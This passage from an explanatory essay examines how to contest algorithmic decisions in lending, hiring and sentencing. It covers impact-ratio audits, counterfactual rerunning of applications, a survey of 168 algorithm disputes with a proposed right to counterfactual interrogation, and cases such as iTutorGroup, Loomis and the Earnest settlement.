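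Suppose a tool recommends 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and recruiters follow 90% of its recommendations and reverse the rest at random. They would select 58% of group A and 42% of group B, so their review would narrow the gap only from 20 percentage points to 16. An auditor should therefore measure the final decisions as well as the tool's recommendations.

A published number can also become a target. Gerchick and colleagues warn of "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors choose whichever data or models give the best-looking results. For example, a vendor could try several cut-off scores and publish the one that lifts the ratio above 0.8. Even a sincere effort to meet a target may not work for long, because a model balanced on its training data may be unbalanced for the people who later apply. Pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before releasing it, yet about 80 positions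 still had an adverse impact on Black applicants. Auditors can reduce both problems by choosing the data, cut-off and measures before they see any results, and by testing again once the model is in use.

### One person's case

Population statistics are weak evidence about any one refusal. The mortgage lender refused 290 people from group B. If it had approved group B at the same rate as group A, it would have refused 200. So even if none of the gap is justified, it accounts for only 90 of the 290 refusals, or 31%. As with the injuries in the negligence example, nobody can tell which 90 they are, and a 31% chance is too low to win an individual case.

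American courts have dealt with this problem in some cases of intentional discrimination. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court held that once the government proves that an employer regularly discriminated, the employer has to show that it rejected each individual for a lawful reason. The employer's stated reasons therefore matter even in a case that began with statistics.

Rerunning one person's application with a detail changed can mislead too. Keita and colleagues found higher average salaries for men in every comparison, but for an individual résumé the difference could go in either direction.

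An employer's own statistics also can't show whether other employers are rejecting the same people. In the pymetrics data, 4% of people who applied for ten positions were rejected for all ten, more than one would expect if the decisions were independent. Every employer could have a good impact ratio while these people were rejected every time. Long runs of rejections like Derek Mobley's are therefore more likely when employers share a vendor.

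### Rare and first-time harms

Some groups are too small to produce reliable statistics. Local Law 144 lets auditors leave out the ratios of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and they often leave out Native Hawaiians and American Indians.

Outcome tests also need many cases to measure rare harms. Suppose the hospital's scheduling agent has handled 1,000 patients without causing a death. An agent that caused a death in 3 of every 1,000 cases on average would still have about a 5% chance of that record, so the hospital cannot confidently rule out a risk that high. To show with the same confidence that the risk was below one in a million, it would need about 3 million cases without a death.

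If a model harms a hospital patient in a new way, there are no earlier outcomes to count, so the patient's family would have to rely on evidence that the hospital or the developer was careless.

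## Checking stated reasons against behaviour

When a lender gives a reason for refusing an applicant, it is making a claim about its model. Anyone who can run the model can test that claim on the applicant's own file. This kind of test can settle an individual case, which population statistics rarely do.

### Two changes to one application

To check whether the lender refused the applicant because of her debt, as it stated in its letter, an expert could lower the debt, leave everything else alone and rerun the model. The expert would then restore the debt and change only something the lender did not cite, such as her neighbourhood.

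| With less debt | With another neighbourhood | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | Refused | Debt mattered, and the neighbourhood alone did not decide the case. The letter looks true. |
| Approved | Approved | Either change would have got her the loan. The letter looks incomplete. |
| Refused | Approved | The neighbourhood decided the case. The letter probably gives the wrong main reason. |
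| Refused | Refused | Neither factor decided the case alone. They may have acted together, or something else was responsible. |

The result depends on how much debt the expert removes. Most lenders would approve someone with a decent income and no debt, so an approval after removing all her debt would be weak evidence for the reason given in the letter. A fairer test would lower her debt ratio to a level typical of applicants who were narrowly approved, with that level chosen before running the model. If the model is a language model, the expert should also rerun the unaltered application several times. If it approves 3 of 20 identical copies, a single approval after a change is weak evidence that the change affected the decision.

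Factors that interact are harder to detect. Suppose the model refuses anyone who has either a debt ratio above 36% or an address in certain neighbourhoods, and the applicant has both. The model would still refuse her if the expert changed only one of these, so the expert would have to change both at once to find out why.

An interaction can also make a letter look better than it is. Suppose the model accepts debt ratios of up to 30% in her neighbourhood and up to 38% elsewhere. Her ratio is 40%, so changing her neighbourhood makes no difference, while cutting her ratio to 20% gets her approved. The letter passes both tests. Yet she must cut her ratio by 10 percentage points to qualify, while someone elsewhere with the same finances must cut it by only 2. The expert could find this by changing the neighbourhood again at a ratio of 35%, or by looking at the model's scores if they show how close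 she came.

Nobody can try every combination of factors. Changing ten factors one at a time takes 10 runs, and changing every pair takes another 45. The expert also has to think of the right factors, although an automated search like the one for unverbalized biases can suggest some.

### Who can run the test

One job applicant, a woman over 55, ran a test like this herself. She applied to iTutorGroup, which hired people to teach English online to students in China. The company's software automatically rejected her, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc*. HR Dive reports that, according to the EEOC's complaint, she applied again about a day later with the same information but a more recent date of birth, and the company offered her an interview.

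The EEOC sued in 2022, alleging that the software rejected all women aged 55 or older and all men aged 60 or older, more than 200 people. The company denied this, but in 2023 it paid $365,000 and agreed not to screen applicants by age or ask for their dates of birth before offering them a job.

Seyfarth, a law firm, points out that the EEOC alleged only a fixed age limit in the application software, though the press often called this a case about AI. A fixed limit is about the easiest thing to find by changing one input. It also helped that the woman could apply again. Someone who reapplied for a mortgage with altered details would be lying to a lender, which is a federal crime.

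Eric Loomis had no way to run such a test. In 2013 Wisconsin prosecutors accused him of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two less serious charges. The judge ruled out probation partly because COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, rated him high risk. Its developer, Northpointe, treated how the tool weighted different factors as a trade secret.

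In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he could not check whether his COMPAS scores were accurate. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected this argument, noting that his report listed 21 questions and answers, including how many times the police had arrested him, and that he could have corrected any mistakes or argued that other information showed the scores to be wrong. But checking the answers would not tell him how the software used them. Loomis also objected that COMPAS took gender into account. Rerunning his assessment with only his gender changed would have shown how much it affected his scores.

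A rerun might not have changed his sentence, however. The trial judge said that he would have imposed the same one without the scores, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on the other factors that supported it. A test of the software cannot show whether a judge is right about his own reasoning. The court forbade judges to treat the score as the deciding factor, and it required reports to carry a warning that, among other things, the developer does not disclose how the tool weighs its factors. Judges may be more cautious after reading the warning, but they cannot work out from it how much to discount a particular score.

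### Stewart's survey of 168 cases

In *Beyond Explanation*, published in March, independent researcher Stewart (2026) uses these two cases to argue that people need evidence more than explanations. Stewart describes five ways a challenge can fail. The person may receive no reason, or a reason but no evidence to check it against. She may have evidence but nowhere to take it, or be able to appeal only to reviewers who follow no clear standards. She may also win her appeal without anyone correcting the decision. Adverse action notices deal only with the lack of a reason.

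To see how much access to evidence matters, Stewart collected 168 legal and regulatory disputes over algorithms from 2012 to 2025, of which 120 had been resolved. Challengers with no access to evidence about the system won 1 of 11 resolved cases, while those with at least some access won 101 of 109. The only winners without access were people locked out of their California unemployment benefits, who succeeded through public and political pressure. Wins included court judgments, settlements of at least $50,000 and formal findings by regulators.

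The quality of the company's explanation seemed to make no difference. Among challengers with access to evidence, those who had received detailed explanations won 34 of 36 cases, and those who had received none won 33 of 35. The four challengers who had a detailed explanation but no access to evidence all lost.

These contrasts do not show that access causes people to win. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, challengers may drop a case when they find nothing wrong in the evidence, and judges may be more willing to order disclosure when a claim already looks strong. Stewart acknowledges these selection effects and describes the results as diagnostic rather than causal.

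Stewart also coded every case alone. Stewart recoded 50 of them two weeks later and made the same judgement about access in 47, which shows consistency but not that anyone else would agree. In borderline cases, Stewart counted challengers as having some access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system. This rule makes the measure of access depend partly on the strength of the claim, so some association between access and winning is inevitable.

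Another problem is that the sample includes the Citibank case, in which employees discriminated, not an algorithm. The totals are also inconsistent. Another table in the paper gives 1 win in 13 without access and 101 in 108 with it, and the appendix lists three cases as having no access that the text describes as lost despite access. Corrections of this size would not remove the contrast between cases with and without access, but the survey cannot show how many of the losers would have won if the law had given them evidence.

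Evidence also does not help without a legal claim. The survey lists six lawsuits against online platforms that failed even though Stewart codes them as having full access. Stewart attributes the failures to a statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The "full access" coding is doubtful, however, because courts dismissed some of these suits, such as *Twitter v. Taamneh*, before the two sides had exchanged evidence.

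### A right to counterfactual interrogation

Stewart's remedy is a right to "counterfactual interrogation". Someone who received an unfavourable decision from an algorithm would have 30 days to ask for access to a test version of the model. She could submit up to 50 altered applications and see the score and ranking for each, but not the model's internals or training data. The company would have to run these applications on the version of the model that decided her case. If it had not kept that version, the law would presume in her favour.

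The proposal differs from the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues suggested, because the applicant, rather than the lender, chooses what to change.

In Stewart's example, Maria Gonzalez, a 58-year-old engineer, scores 0.42 for a job that requires 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises her score to 0.71. Changing her name to Michael Gordon raises it to 0.58, and replacing two older technologies on her résumé with newer ones raises it to 0.69. The employer would then have to justify these differences and could not simply answer "we don't know why."

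The example also shows how easily such results can mislead. Experience with a newer technology is a different qualification, so a good hiring model might well reward it. Changing the graduation year also makes the application odd, because the résumé still lists 25 years of experience. Stewart accepts that people will disagree about which changes should make no difference, and leaves that decision to whoever hears the appeal.

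An applicant would have grounds for appeal if such a change flipped the decision or moved her ranking by more than 15 percentile points, or by more than 5 if she was close to the cut-off. Three or more changes that fitted a known pattern of discrimination would also be enough. All of these criteria concern factors that affect the result when they should not. But if a lender falsely gives debt as its reason, the applicant may find that lowering her debt hardly moves her score when it should. Stewart wants borrowers to be able to test disputed debts, but this result would not meet any of the criteria. A version of the right meant to enforce adverse action notices would have to include it as a ground for appeal.

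#### Gaming, trade secrets and cost

Companies would object that applicants could use the tests to learn how to beat the model. Stewart replies that 50 queries are far too few to map a complicated model, and that fair housing groups have sent out test applicants since 1968 without any such problem. The point about queries is plausible for a model with many interacting inputs but wrong for very simple ones. If a lender's score is just income minus debt ratio, three queries are enough to work out how much each factor counts. But an applicant who knows this still has to earn more or owe less to raise their score, and lenders can verify both.

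The limit also disadvantages honest applicants. Stewart points out that someone who tests ten factors separately could use up all 50 queries without learning how the factors interact, and treats this as a protection against gaming. But it would equally protect a lender whose model penalised a neighbourhood only in combination with another factor.

Companies might also cheat by making the model behave better in the test version than in ordinary use. Stewart suggests unannounced tests by regulators, mandatory logs and penalties. These seem essential, because the applicant would have no way of noticing the cheating.

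Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle than they were for Loomis, since the company reveals only scores. But people could pool their scores to copy the model. If 1,000 refused applicants made 50 queries each, their 50,000 scores might be enough to build a reasonably accurate copy of a credit model with 20 inputs. Stewart proposes that companies watch for coordinated queries, and that licensed representatives run the tests instead for sensitive systems such as fraud detection.

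Stewart estimates that the testing system would add a single-digit percentage to the cost of deploying a model. The estimate draws on credit report disputes, which cost $5 to $10 each to handle and which about 4% of American borrowers file each year. But handling those disputes does not require a credit bureau to keep old models running or hear appeals like these.

The appeals could be the most expensive part. By Stewart's rough figures, about 8% of changes would shift an applicant's ranking by 20 percentile points. Someone who used all 50 queries could expect about four such shifts, and Stewart's proposed threshold for an appeal is only 15 points. Almost anyone who kept trying would find grounds for appeal. Requiring applicants to repeat a surprising result, or to say in advance what they were testing, would prevent many appeals based on chance results.

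Most people would not know what to test. Stewart proposes a standard set of 10 to 15 automated tests, a plain-language report, and publicly funded testers for difficult cases.

### Finding people who do not know they have a case

A right that people can use only by filing a complaint doesn't help those who never suspect a problem. Kim and Eisler think this is the main reason so few disparate impact cases against algorithms have succeeded, and they propose three ways to detect disparities without waiting for a victim to complain.

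Kim and Eisler would give people who test algorithms with made-up applications the right to sue. This would extend *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), in which the Supreme Court held that a Black tester could sue a company that falsely told her it had no flats available, even though she never meant to rent one. They also cite a 2020 ruling that researchers do not commit a federal computer crime merely by using fictitious profiles that break a website's terms of service.

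The extension may be harder than they suggest. The Fair Housing Act gives everyone a right to truthful information about available homes, and a tester whose fictitious application is rejected may not have suffered a comparable injury. Testers are also better suited to hiring than to lending, because an invented borrower has no credit history.

The second proposal would make employers, lenders and landlords report the results of their algorithms by race, sex and other protected characteristics. Large American employers already file similar reports about their workforces. Mortgage lenders report their decisions by race, and most also report why they refused people. A regulator could use the mortgage reports to look for lenders that often cite debt when refusing applicants whose debt ratios are no higher than those of people they approved. This pattern would show which lenders to investigate,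 though it would not prove that any refusal letter was false.

Kim and Eisler want regulators to have a right to audit algorithms and see their overall results, without access to source code or trade secrets. Overall results can reveal a disparity, but checking a stated reason requires running the model on individual files, so the right would have to include that too. It would also depend on regulators who want to use it, which leaves state regulators, since federal agencies have given up disparate impact claims.

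### Making opacity count against its owner

The law can also pressure companies by deciding who loses when nobody can explain a model. In an American disparate impact case, once the worker has shown a disparity, the employer must prove business necessity. The EU's Product Liability Directive lets courts presume a defect when a manufacturer withholds evidence, or when technical complexity makes a likely defect excessively difficult to prove.

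The American burden depends on a measured disparity and applies equally to a model that everyone understands. Opacity matters only if it makes the practice harder to defend. The European presumptions instead address missing or incomprehensible evidence, and a patient injured by an insulin pump can use them without statistics about other patients.

Kim and Eisler argue that the burden of proving business necessity gives companies a reason to build interpretable models. But as long as courts accept validation studies of opaque models, companies can run those instead.

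Companies can meet both outcome-testing rules and explanation mandates with paperwork that shows little about how a model behaves. A company can answer a demand for disclosure with thousands of pages that nobody can use, and it can defend a hiring test with a study that found a statistically significant but tiny correlation. One way to tell evidence from paperwork is to ask whether the result could have gone against the company. A study that compares test scores with later job performance might show that the model doesn't work. Rerunning a dosing model on a patient's readings might produce a dangerous dose. A policy stating that the company values accuracy can't produce an unfavourable result, and neither can an explanation that the model generated about itself.

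By this standard, the presumption for complex products is better designed than the one for withheld evidence. A manufacturer can escape the withheld-evidence presumption by handing over its files, but files alone do not make an opaque model easier to understand. To rebut the complexity presumption, the manufacturer has to show something about how the product behaves. Courts still should not dismiss paperwork altogether, because nobody can rerun a decision without the original inputs and the right version of the model.

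### The Earnest settlement

Massachusetts's July 2025 settlement with the student lender Earnest covered claims about both outcomes and reasons. The Attorney General's Office set out the terms in an *Assurance of Discontinuance*, in which Earnest denied the allegations.

Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the average default rate at each applicant's college. The state alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. It also alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact and designed a later model at least partly to copy decisions made under the earlier system. Until 2023, Earnest automatically refused applicants who were neither citizens nor green card holders.

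The claims about reasons concerned a drop-down menu from which employees had to choose a reason when they refused an application. Versions of the menu left out some of the educational factors that the models used, so employees picked another reason when the real one was missing. Earnest later used software to generate the reasons. When the software failed to produce a specific one, an employee had to work out why the model had rejected the applicant, without any insight into how the model had produced that result.

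The state gave college default rates as one example in both sets of claims. An applicant denied a loan because of her college might therefore have received a letter giving a different reason, and would not have known to suspect the factor producing the disparity. A counterfactual test could have exposed this by changing only the college on her application.

Earnest paid $2.5 million and agreed to stop using college default rates and school rankings. It must test its underwriting models for discrimination every year. It must also record each model's parameters and dates of use, along with the inputs and prediction for every application. An investigator would need all of these records to rerun the model on a refused application.

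The agreement also requires methods for ensuring that Earnest uses interpretable models and for validating "each reason on every individual Adverse Action Notice". This goes well beyond what Regulation B spells out, but the agreement does not specify how to validate a reason. Earnest could rerun each refused application with the cited problem corrected, or have an employee compare the letter with the software's list of reasons. The comparison would catch errors caused by the menu of reasons, but not errors in the software's list.

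The claims about college default rates and inaccurate notices both relied partly on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but only the claim about notices fits how federal agencies now read the Act. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office can ask Earnest for its raw data to check its compliance, but refused applicants gain no such right and still receive only the letter.
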